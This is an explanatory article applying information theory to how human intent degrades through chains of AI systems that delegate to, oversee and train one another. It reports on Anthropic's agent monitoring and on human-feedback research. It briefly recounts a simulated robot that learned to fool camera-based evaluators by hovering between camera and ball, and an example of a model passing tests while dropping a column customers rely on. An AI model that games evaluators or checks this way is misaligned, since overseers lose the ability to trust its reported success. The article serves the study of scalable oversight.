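# Information loss about human intent across stacked layers of AI-supervised AI

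## What does it mean for human intent to be lost in a chain of AI supervisors?

Companies now use AI systems to instruct, grade and train other AI systems. A person still gives the first instructions, but the model that does the work may receive only another model's interpretation of them. Researchers who study information loss in these chains want to know how much the last system can still learn about what the person wanted.

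Suppose an engineer asks a coding assistant to speed up a slow export function without changing anything that customers see. The assistant splits up the job and tells a second model to make the export faster and keep all the tests passing. The second model does both, but it also drops a column that no test covers and that one large customer reads every morning. Neither model ignored its instruction, but the assistant replaced the engineer's condition about what customers see with one about what the tests cover. Nobody could work out the difference from the second instruction alone.

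The engineer here is the *principal*, the person or group whose wishes an AI system should serve. *Intent* is what the principal wants, which covers both general values and the particular request. Each AI system that instructs, judges or trains the next one in the chain is a *layer*.

The division of labour in the example is common. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better, so each of their instructions had to guide more work.

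### Three kinds of chain, two directions of flow

The export job is a case of *delegation*, in which one agent hands part of a task to another while the task is running. A misunderstanding during delegation usually spoils one job, and the engineer can often catch it and explain again.

In *oversight*, a model reads another model's work and grades it, blocks it or passes it to a person. The principal's intent reaches the reviewing model as a guideline, such as a page on what counts as careless code, and the model has to decide how the page applies to a case its writer didn't anticipate.

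The same guideline can also be used to train a new model, which makes the chain one of *training*. A grading model scores thousands of answers against the page, and training adjusts the new model until its answers score well. The new model may never receive the page itself. The grader's misreadings are carried into the new model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so affect every job it does later, including grading the next model.

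Intent passes down these chains from the principal to the last layer, while evidence about behaviour passes up as grades, warnings and summaries, which the principal uses to judge whether the work came out as intended. The two flows depend on each other. For example, an engineer could still repair the instruction after learning of the missing column from a report, but not after receiving only "all tests pass".

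Human reviewers can end up seeing very little of the AI activity that a monitoring system flags. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in September, describes a system that monitors the company's AI agents after they have acted. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. If a harmful action ranks below those, no human reviewer sees it by this route.

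These agents do a large part of the company's work. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times the daily volume of 2024, though the company does not specify what counts as a contribution. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, with about 30,000 agents active on the main internal platform at any one time. IT之家 reports that Claude led under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI system completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while people only supervise, which is the level just below full autonomy on a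 scale from the research group Epoch AI. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. But the company is handing over more and more of AI development to AI systems, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend could end in a system that designs and develops its own successor.

Anthropic published the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outsiders a view of what happens inside frontier labs. The 26% figure, which is the public's evidence about how much work AI leads, depends on two layers of AI judgment. According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff and models carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

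### General values and particular requests

General values and particular requests fail to get through for different reasons. Values such as not destroying people's data or deceiving the customer apply across jobs, and a model trained on much of the internet can already understand them fairly well, whatever the layer above passes on. But the second model could not have learned from general training data that one customer relies on one column. It could learn that only by being told or by checking.

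A model may also retain the request word for word but lack the value that would keep it from faking test results to meet the deadline. Correctly executing a request is therefore weak evidence about a model's values, and its good conduct in general does little to show that a particular request passed through the chain intact.

### Bits, channels and capacity

Information theory offers a way to count what gets through. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. *Entropy*, written H, is the average uncertainty about something, in bits:

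H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. If an engineer might make any of eight requests with equal probability, the entropy is 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes/no questions single one out. If 95% of requests are of one kind and 5% of another, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, since a guess is usually right.

Entropy here measures uncertainty across the requests that engineers might have made, so the engineer's single request has no entropy by itself. Anyone who wants to measure lost intent first has to choose a probability distribution over those possible requests. A wish that every principal shares and every model already assumes adds no entropy, because no message needs to carry it.

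*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing one thing tells you about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. It is zero when X and Y have nothing to do with each other. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, use an equivalent definition, which measures how far the joint behaviour of X and Y departs from what it would be if the two were unrelated.

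A *channel* is any step that turns a message into a possibly altered message. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output for each possible input. The assistant that rewrites the engineer's request is a channel, and so is a grader that turns an essay into "pass" or "fail". The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can carry per use when the sender uses each input with the best possible frequency. A pass/fail grade has a capacity of at most 1 bit, regardless of the grader's skill.

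A channel destroys information when it maps different messages to the same output. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (Noël, 2026) shows this with small cases in which Alice sends Bob one of three messages. If the channel swaps the messages around by a fixed code, it destroys nothing, because Bob can learn the code from examples and reverse it. If the channel attaches the result of a coin flip, Bob still has Alice's message. But if it maps two of the messages to the same output, Bob receives only 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of entropy in Alice's choice, assuming the three messages are equally likely. Noise causes the same kind of loss when the output can't hold both the message and the noise, because different messages then end up looking alike.

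The export job fits this description because the second model would have received the same instruction whether the engineer cared only about the tests or about everything customers see. The assistant lost this distinction before the second model wrote any code.

### The data processing inequality

Let U be the engineer's intent, X the request as the engineer typed it, and Y the instruction that the assistant wrote from it. The three form a *Markov chain*, written U → X → Y, if Y depends on U only through X. Polyanskiy and Wu put the condition in terms of independence: once X is known, U and Y have no further connection. For every such chain the *data processing inequality* holds:

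I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X).

Processing a message, without other access to its source, cannot add information about that source. The proof is short. One can count what X and Y together reveal about U in either order, X first or Y first, and the totals must agree:

I(U;X) + I(U;Y|X) = I(U;Y) + I(U;X|Y).

The vertical bar means "given": I(U;Y|X) is what Y adds about U for someone who already has X. In a Markov chain that term is zero. What remains is

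I(U;X) − I(U;Y) = I(U;X|Y),

and mutual information is never negative, so the inequality follows. The last line also gives "lost" an exact meaning. The loss at the assistant's step is whatever a reader of the instruction would still learn about the engineer's wishes by going back to the original request. If the original would add nothing, the step lost nothing, even if the assistant changed every word. With more layers the same bound applies at each step, so the information about U can stay level or fall.

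If an assistant expands a ten-word request into a two-page specification with only those ten words to go on, the added detail is information about the assistant, even though it may seem to add to the intent. Noël makes the general point that a channel can create information, but that this new information is irrelevant to anything earlier in the chain. The specification may still be useful. The inequality concerns how much information a message holds, not how hard it is to extract, so performance can improve along a chain even as information about intent is lost. A second model, for example, may well do better work from the specification than from the terse original.

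The argument depends on the words "only through X", which are false of many real systems. The second model might have the engineer's request attached to its instruction. The assistant might read the company's code, or a log that shows which customers download which columns. Either model might know from its original training what customers tend to mind. Each of these is *side information*, knowledge about intent that a layer has from elsewhere, and it creates a path from U to Y that bypasses X. Y can then hold more information about the engineer's intent than the engineer's own message did. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because its premise doesn't hold in that case. Anyone who cites the inequality against a chain of AI supervisors therefore needs to explain what each layer can see besides the message from the layer above.

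### Reading an agreement rate as bits

Experiments on AI supervision seldom report mutual information. They report agreement, such as how often a model's verdict matches a person's. For a yes/no question the conversion is simple, provided that both answers are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions. At an agreement rate a, each verdict carries

1 − H(a) bits, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a).

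This is the *binary symmetric channel*, which flips each bit with a fixed probability, and 1 − H(a) is also its capacity.

| Agreement with the person | Bits per question |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

Information falls fastest as agreement first drops below 100%. A grader that matches the person nine times in ten has already lost nearly half of the information. At 75% agreement, halfway between guessing and perfection, less than a fifth is left. The last row works like Noël's fixed code, in that a grader that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten if the reader knows to reverse its answers.

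Both conditions matter when applying the table to a real experiment. If the question is lopsided, a high agreement rate may mean nothing. For example, if 95% of the requests in a safety check are harmless, a model that always answers "harmless" agrees with the human reviewers 95% of the time, but its answers carry no information. If the errors are lopsided, verdicts can carry more information than the table indicates. Suppose half of all answers are good, and a grader passes every good answer and half of the bad ones. It agrees with the person 75% of the time, but its verdicts carry 0.31 bits instead of the 0.19 they would carry with symmetric errors, because every "fail" is correct. When the question is balanced, 1 − H(a) is the least information that verdicts with agreement rate a can carry.

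### Bits and what they are worth

Mutual information weights a distinction by how uncertain it is, regardless of its consequences. Suppose the engineer's request specifies whether to indent with tabs or spaces and whether to work on the live database or a test copy. If the two options in each choice are equally likely, each choice carries 1 bit, so a chain that preserves only the indentation choice scores the same as one that preserves only the database choice.

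Much information loss is harmless or even helpful. When an assistant cuts the greetings and second thoughts from the engineer's long message, it discards a lot of information, but the second model may serve the engineer better as a result.

Rare prohibitions are worrying because a chain can lose them with little effect on average information. Suppose one request in a thousand forbids any contact with customer records. Whether a given request includes this prohibition has an entropy of about 0.011 bits, so even if the chain dropped the prohibition every time, the average information about intent would fall by no more than that.

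## How much about intent does human feedback carry?

A principal's intent can be lost while they are communicating it, before any AI layer handles it. In training, people mostly communicate intent by judging examples of a model's work. They pick the better of two answers, give a score or mark an action as unsafe. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats this step as a channel with two stages. A person's intent U leads to a judgement H about the case at hand, which leads to the feedback Y that the model receives. In the export job, the engineer might want customers to notice no change (U), skim the new code and conclude that it looks safe (H), and then click "approve" (Y).

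Each stage has its own limit. Cognitive capacity is the most information about intent that a person can work into a judgement. Articulation capacity is the most information about the judgement that the feedback can express. Cao computes both for a given distribution of intents and a given context S, which is whatever both sides can see, such as the prompt and the answers under review. Since Y depends on U only through H, the data processing inequality applies:

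I(U;Y|S) ≤ min{I(U;H|S), I(H;Y|S)} ≤ C,

where C is the smaller of the two capacities, averaged over contexts. A careful reviewer who has only an approve button loses information at the second stage. A longer feedback form would fix that, but it would do nothing for a reviewer who misread the code.

### A floor under the error

If feedback carries at most C bits, how often must a learner get the intent wrong? *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower limit. Suppose the intent is one of M equally likely possibilities, and the learner guesses which one after seeing Y. At least log₂ M − C bits of uncertainty remain at that point. Finding out whether the guess was right would remove at most 1 bit of this. After a right guess nothing is left to learn, and after a wrong one at most log₂ M bits are left. So

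log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + P(error) × log₂ M,

which rearranges to P(error) ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

To turn wrong guesses into bad outcomes, Cao assumes a *separable codebook*: a list of M intents, each paired with an action that suits it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the action costs at most ε under its own intent and at least ε + Δ under any other. Cao also assumes that no action suits two of the intents at once. The average loss is then at least

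(ε + Δ)(1 − (C + log 2)/log M),

or zero if the formula comes out negative. Cao uses natural logarithms, in which log 2 is the 1 bit from the derivation above.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely intents (10 bits) and the feedback carries 2 bits about them. If the right action has a loss of 0 and every other action has a loss of 1, then ε = 0 and Δ = 1. The floor is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70, so the learner acts wrongly at least 70% of the time. Reducing the error to 10% would take at least 8 bits.

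The true error can be much higher than the floor. If the 2 bits come from a perfect answer to a question with four possible answers, 256 intents remain and the learner guesses wrong 99.6% of the time. If the person instead reveals the whole intent one time in five and nothing otherwise, the average is still 2 bits, but the error is about 80%.

The floor also depends heavily on how much the intents differ. In one of Cao's examples, the intent is a ranking and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible rankings, or 21.8 bits, but two rankings may disagree on only one pair out of 45. For that codebook, 2 bits of feedback give a floor of about 0.02. A codebook of fewer, more distinct rankings would have a higher floor, but still far below 0.70. People's wishes are probably more like rankings than like 1,024 incompatible demands, since one piece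 of work can serve many similar wishes fairly well.

### Do more labels help?

The formula does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". This follows from the model's setup, in which each case has its own newly drawn intent and the learner sees one signal about that intent before acting. Feedback on other cases doesn't help because it concerns other intents. Cao does show that m cases can together yield up to m times C bits (plus whatever the contexts reveal), but those bits are spread over m different intents.

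That is a reasonable picture of particular requests. What one engineer wanted from an export function says little about what the next engineer wants from a login page. It is a poor picture of general values, which stay much the same from one case to the next. If U is one fixed message and the errors in the labels are independent, then

I(U;Y₁,…,Yₘ) ≤ m × C,

up to the entropy of U itself. In the worked case, the floor then falls with every label:

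| Labels about one fixed intent | Most they can carry | Floor on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 bits | 0.30 |
| 4 | 8 bits | 0.10 |
| 5 | 10 bits | 0 |

Five labels can be enough to identify one intent out of 1,024, because five four-way questions have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. This works only if each question splits the remaining intents into four equal groups and the person makes no mistakes.

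But m × C is a maximum. Someone who gives the same answer to the same question five times has still given only 2 bits. The labels can carry even less if they all come from a single mistaken judgement. Suppose the engineer believes that no customer reads the missing column. Every approval then passes through that one belief, so the chain is U → H → (Y₁,…,Yₘ), and all the labels together carry no more than I(U;H), however many there are. Cao's conclusion does hold in that case. So whether more labels help depends largely on whether the people giving them make the same mistakes.

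Cao's proof also assumes that the intent's position in the codebook is independent of the context, so the learner starts with all 1,024 possibilities open. A model that has learned from pretraining what people usually want, or that is given a written constitution, starts with fewer. If the context narrows 1,024 intents to 32, the same 2 bits give a floor of 0.40, and if it narrows them to eight, the formula gives zero. *The Alignment Bottleneck* contains no experiments, and nobody can yet say what M or C is for a real group of raters. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that current training methods are near such a floor.

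### What one comparison can carry

The most familiar kind of feedback is the pairwise comparison. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person sees two answers and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers people pick. The choice has two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most 1 bit of information. Similarly, a rating on a five-point scale can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, notes that human noise lowers the amount further.

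Real comparisons usually carry less than 1 bit, partly because many are predictable. If nine out of ten people with different wishes would choose the same answer because it is clearly better, the choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Raters also make mistakes. With balanced, symmetric errors, a rater who expresses the intended preference 75% of the time conveys 0.19 bits per comparison. Identifying one of 1,024 fixed intents takes at least 10 perfect comparisons, but at least 53 from this rater, even if each is the most useful comparison available. Some of the information in a choice is also unrelated to intent, for example that the rater prefers long answers or was in a hurry.

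A hundred thousand comparisons could still carry a lot of information about values that many people share. They are much less suited to conveying a detail like the engineer's column, because they can carry information about it only if it affects at least one of them.

### Mistakes that people share

In a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe five weak points in the way people supervise AI:

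- their judgements are biased and shift with the context
- they hold different values and dispute them
- they can attend to only so much and review only so many cases
- they have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise
- they can't reliably check work that is beyond their expertise

Hiring more raters directly increases only the amount of work people can review. If raters share a bias, or if none of them has the expertise to see that a proof is wrong, they give the same wrong labels. When raters disagree about values, there is no single U for their labels to describe, and a model trained on the pooled labels may learn a compromise that none of them wanted.

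Psychologists have studied many of these distortions for decades. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop outline by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others, mentions context effects, in which an irrelevant third option changes which of two others people prefer; anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls an estimate towards it; and satisficing, in which people stop looking once something seems good enough. The research agenda in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* also includes idiosyncratic priors and moral blind spots. Averaging over many raters should remove idiosyncratic priors, which differ from rater to rater, but it won't remove a moral blind spot that a whole society shares.

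*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that are vague and hard to check. It also argues that existing oversight schemes may fail because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge questions that safety depends on, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The majority view of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models. If the items had all been balanced yes/no questions with symmetric errors, 62.5% accuracy would amount to less than 0.05 bits per verdict. They weren't, so that figure is only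 a rough indication. The study also selected tasks on which models often fail, so everyday feedback is probably more accurate.

The raters were still useful because they and Sonnet erred on different questions. On 12.7% of the items, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. The raters' errors were also less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). This suggests that in a chain of AI supervisors, adding a human verdict to a model's verdict helps more than adding a second model's verdict.

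AI assistance seems to reduce that advantage. In one condition, raters chose among up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. With Gemini's help, the raters' overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong on its own. With Sonnet's candidates, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't isolate the effect of the assistance.

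In the notation used so far, if A is the model's answer, the human contribution is I(U;Y|A), the information the feedback adds about the right answer once A is known. A rater who always agrees with the model contributes nothing by this measure, even if agreeing makes the rater more accurate. A company that tracks only its raters' accuracy could therefore see it rise while the feedback becomes less informative.

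### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

Some shared mistakes are predictable, and a learner that can predict a mistake can correct for it. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watched videos and rewarded the robot for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked like a grasp, so the evaluators approved. Ordinary training reinforces whatever the robot did to earn approval, so the robot learns to hold its hand between the camera and the ball. More labels from the same camera would only strengthen this behavior.

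Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the evaluators believed they saw. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand grasps the ball", and assume that a person puts some value r on each feature. If a is the strength with which a feature is actually present and b is the strength that the evaluator believes it has, then

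feedback = Σ b × r, and true worth = Σ a × r,

where both sums run over all the features. A learner that knows b can work backwards from the feedback to the values r, and then use them to score what really happened. In the robot's case, approval for a believed grasp shows that the evaluators value grasping, and the hand in front of the ball earns nothing from it.

Some values may stay unknown. If the evaluators think that every video shows a grasp, their feedback contains no information about how they feel about a hand that only hovers. A second camera that lets them recognise hovering would supply the missing information. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluators' beliefs, taken over everything they observe, linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur in the environment.

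The gain in information can be large. Suppose a robot can take either of two actions, and the principal is equally likely to want either one. The evaluator mistakes one action for the other in a random half of the videos. The approvals carry no information about which action the principal wants if the learner doesn't know which half, but each carries 1 bit if it does. The data processing inequality still holds, because the learner has gained knowledge of the channel, just as Bob could reverse Noël's fixed code once he had learned it.

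All this depends on knowing what evaluators believe, but nobody has a list of the features people think in or knows how strongly they perceive each one. Lang and Forré therefore require only a belief model flexible enough to represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this. It would also put another AI layer between the principal and the learner, and an error in how that layer represented people's beliefs would lead to a matching error in interpreting their feedback.

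### Explaining a larger system to a smaller one

The robot's evaluators made mistakes because too little information about its behaviour reached them. Nixon studies this upward flow by asking how many bits a system with a large memory must send for a system with a smaller memory to act as the sender intends. When Nixon applies the theory to oversight, the AI is the sender and the human is the receiver, so the "intent" in the theorems is the AI's (its beliefs, its choice of actions and the value it expects). The results mainly concern how well a person can follow what an AI system is doing.

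Nixon represents each agent as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Two histories of observations fall into the same class for an agent if no machine of its size could tell them apart by what happens next. An agent with more states has finer classes. In one simulated environment, an agent with 16 states distinguishes 781 classes of history and an agent with one state distinguishes 289. If all the classes are equally common, the sender needs at least

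log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 = 1.43 bits

per step to make up the difference. The reason is a matter of counting. R bits can label at most 2ᴿ things, so if more than 2ᴿ of the sender's classes fall within one of the receiver's, at least two of them get the same label. The receiver then can't respond differently to situations that the sender treats as different.

Nixon tested the theory on eight small simulated environments, the best known of which, RockSample, has 257 states. There the critical rate was 3 bits per step. The measured distortion stayed above 0.73 at lower rates and fell to 0.52, but not to zero, at higher ones. The counting formula can also overstate the requirement. When the agents in the first environment behaved near-optimally and predictably, the theoretical minimum dropped from 1.43 bits to 0.08, because the receiver could anticipate most of the sender's messages. Nixon also discusses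 language models but calls that case an analogy. Nobody knows how to count such classes for a person or a large language model, so the theory doesn't yet provide a way to calculate how many bits an overseer needs.

One of the theorems covers chains of intermediate agents. If a message passes through k stages, the rate needed to connect the two ends directly with error at most ε is no more than the sum of the stages' rates, with each stage held to an error of ε/k. With five stages and a total allowed error of 10%, each stage is allowed 2%. Nixon suggests on this basis that people could align a very capable system through intermediate ones. The inequality shows that this works if every stage stays within its share of the allowed error. It doesn't show that using intermediate systems lowers the total rate needed, because the direct rate is at most the sum of the stages' rates.

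### Agreeing on many objectives

Feedback and explanation can also go back and forth until both sides agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, works out how much communication that takes. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each agent starts with its own beliefs, and the agents exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect nearly the same score, to within ε and with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case any procedure needs at least on the order of

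M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Tightening the tolerance from 10% to 1% only doubles it. For some narrower classes of procedure, the bound also grows with the number of situations in which the objectives apply and with how far apart the agents' beliefs were at the start.

The agents in this proof are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and exchange messages without noise. Nayebi chose these conditions, reasoning that if ideal agents need this much communication to agree, real ones will not find it easier. But the theorem shows only that some objectives and starting beliefs require this much. Human values overlap, and a pretrained model already shares many of people's expectations, so a typical case could require much less communication. Nayebi reports no tests on real models. The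 factor of N² also comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree, whereas a chain of supervision needs only its last system to match the principal.

Agents can also agree without the AI having learned what people intend. Nayebi's condition compares the agents' expectations with each other, so it would be satisfied whether the AI learned people's views or people adopted the AI's.

Nayebi concludes that developers should settle on a small set of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values. Nayebi also shows that, for a class of procedures in which agents with limited computing power estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, two agents whose beliefs differ by a small amount ν may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start to resolve the difference. If they disagree only about something that happens once in 10,000 cases, they may need roughly 10,000 samples. Nayebi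 therefore recommends that overseers concentrate on the cases where mistakes would be most dangerous, since feedback spread evenly over all cases would mostly miss them.

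## How fast does a message fade from layer to layer?

The data processing inequality rules out any gain of information about intent as a message moves down a chain, but it sets no minimum loss. A chain of perfect copyists would lose nothing. How quickly the information fades depends on what each layer does to the message. A chain is easiest to analyse when each layer works only from the message it receives, with no side information and no chance to ask again.

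### The most that a layer can preserve

A *strong data processing inequality* puts a number on the loss for a given channel. If U → X → Y is a Markov chain as before, then

I(U;Y) ≤ η × I(U;X).

The number η (eta) is the channel's *contraction coefficient*. Polyanskiy and Wu express it as the highest ratio of I(U;Y) to I(U;X) over all sources U and choices of messages X. A layer with η = 0.5 therefore loses at least half of the information about intent that reaches it. Coefficients multiply along a chain, so ten such layers leave less than a thousandth of the original information.

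For a channel with finitely many messages, η is below 1 if every pair of messages has at least one possible output in common, a result that Polyanskiy and Wu credit to Ahlswede and Gács. If even one pair has no output in common, η is 1, and the strong inequality gives no tighter bound than the ordinary one.

AI layers that handle text are probably close to that case. A competent assistant will rarely turn "translate the help page" and "speed up the export" into the same instruction, so that distinction can survive a very long chain. But the same assistant may often blur "change nothing customers see" with "change nothing the tests cover". A single coefficient for the whole layer doesn't show this difference, so tracking each distinction separately makes more sense.

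### One yes/no answer, ten layers

Suppose the engineer has decided whether the export's columns may change, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Each layer passes the answer on but flips it 10% of the time, independently of the other layers. After two layers, the answer is right if neither layer flipped it or both did, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Each layer shrinks the lead over guessing by the same factor. The lead is 40 percentage points after one layer and 32 after two, which is 0.8 times as much. With an error rate δ the factor is 1 − 2δ, so agreement with the engineer after k layers is

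½ + ½(1 − 2δ)ᵏ.

When the lead is small, the information is roughly proportional to the square of the lead, so the contraction coefficient of this channel is (1 − 2δ)², or 0.64 at a 10% error rate.

| Layers | Agreement at 10% error | Bits | Agreement at 3% error | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 97% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 | 94% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 | 87% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 | 77% | 0.22 |
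| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 | 65% | 0.06 |

When each layer is right nine times in ten, the answer after ten layers is barely better than a coin toss. About 120 independent answers from such chains would add up to one bit of information. Small improvements in each layer matter a great deal in a long chain. Reducing the error from 10% to 3% per layer leaves about 26 times as much information after ten layers.

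The first layer destroys 47% of the information, while later layers destroy closer to 36% of what reaches them. *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels* (Calmon, Polyanskiy and Wu, 2017) shows that, in general, a larger share can survive when less information comes in. The coefficient is the largest share that can survive a layer, so multiplying it across layers gives an upper limit slightly above the true value. For ten layers at 10% error, the limit is 0.64¹⁰ = 0.012 bits, and the true value is 0.008 bits.

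If a message can take several routes, Polyanskiy and Wu calculate the limit by supposing that each layer is open with probability η. The share of information that arrives can't exceed the chance that at least one route is open all the way. With η = 0.64, the limit is 11% for one five-layer route and 20% for two separate ones.

Some noisy chains fade much more slowly. Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, analysed relays that send a number through bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and have a limited average signal strength. Over n relays, the information falls only in proportion to log log n / log n, which is 0.28 for a thousand relays and 0.19 for a million. The contraction coefficient here is 1, because a sender can stay within the average limit by sending zero nearly all the time and, rarely, a very large signal that noise can hardly hide.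 Written instructions are not Gaussian signals, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it shows that geometric decay requires the noise at every layer to blur every pair of messages by at least some fixed amount.

### Visible gaps and silent errors

Writers on AI agents often use a simpler formula. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book-length preprint, suppose that each handover preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε. The share lost after k handovers is then

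1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

At 3% per handover, a chain loses 14.1% of the intent over five handovers and 26.3% over ten. In the yes/no chain, the same rate destroys 57% of the information over five handovers and 78% over ten.

The formulas differ because they describe different kinds of failure. The survival formula fits an *erasure channel*, which delivers a message either intact or as a visible blank. Calmon and colleagues note that this channel keeps exactly 1 − ε of the information it receives, so 74% is left after ten layers. In the yes/no chain, a wrong answer looks just like a right one, so the reader has to distrust every answer.

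A 3% error rate also loses more information than a 3% rate of blanks. Flipping an answer 3% of the time has the same effect as replacing it with a coin toss 6% of the time, since half of the tosses give the right answer. If each layer left a visible blank 6% of the time, 54% of the information would survive ten layers. If each layer filled those blanks with coin tosses, 22% would survive.

The assistant in the export job made a silent error because the instruction it wrote looked complete. If it had added "not sure what customers can see", the second model would have had a reason to ask.

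Silent errors do less damage when a message has many possible values. Suppose the engineer chooses among 1,024 equally likely requests, and each layer replaces the request with a random wrong one 3% of the time. After ten layers, about 6.5 of the original 10 bits remain.

| What each of ten layers does | Information left |
|---|---|
| Leaves a visible blank 3% of the time | 74% |
| Silently picks a wrong request out of 1,024, 3% of the time | 65% |
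| Leaves a visible blank 6% of the time | 54% |
| Silently flips a yes/no answer 3% of the time | 22% |

With 1,024 options, two errors almost never cancel out, so the original request arrives 74% of the time, as the survival formula predicts. The formula is therefore a fair estimate of how often a detailed request gets through unchanged, but it overstates how much information gets through when nobody can tell which requests have changed.

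All of these figures assume that errors are independent and equally common at every layer. Darapaneni and colleagues present their formula as a conceptual model with illustrative numbers, and list how such losses compound in real agent chains as an open research question. Real losses could be more concentrated. Once the assistant replaces the condition about customers with one about tests, every later layer may pass on "keep all the tests passing" word for word. The chain then loses a lot at one step and nothing afterwards, so no constant ε describes it well.

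### What survives an endless chain

In the game of telephone, each player whispers to the next what they think they heard. The words usually come out scrambled, but if every player repeats the same number of words, the last player still knows how long the original message was. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, generalised this observation in the *Telephone Theorem*. Information about the first message can't rise along a Markov chain and can't fall below zero, so it must settle at some level. Wentworth concludes that, in the long run, a chain either conserves information perfectly or loses it completely. The conserved information is carried by quantities that stay equal from one message to the next.

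Leon Lang, who also worked on the belief models described earlier, restated the condition for a lossless step in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. Let M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … be a Markov chain in which each message has finitely many possible values. The step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses no information about M₀ if and only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ for which

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

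and which keep everything that their messages reveal about M₀.

The function f(m) can be the list of probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the possible original messages after seeing m. A step is lossless if an ideal reader would always assign the same probabilities after seeing the new message as after seeing the old one.

Put this way, the theorem is close to a tautology, because a quantity that can only fall and has a floor must level off, and a step that loses nothing leaves an ideal reader's beliefs unchanged. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan prove a general version but doubt that it shows as much as Wentworth suggested. In their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they point out that the theorem also holds for a chain that loses nothing, so it doesn't imply that only a small summary survives. The conserved quantities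 also don't have to be exactly equal at any finite step. Information can travel indefinitely through approximate matches that keep improving, for example when each layer holds more independent copies than the last.

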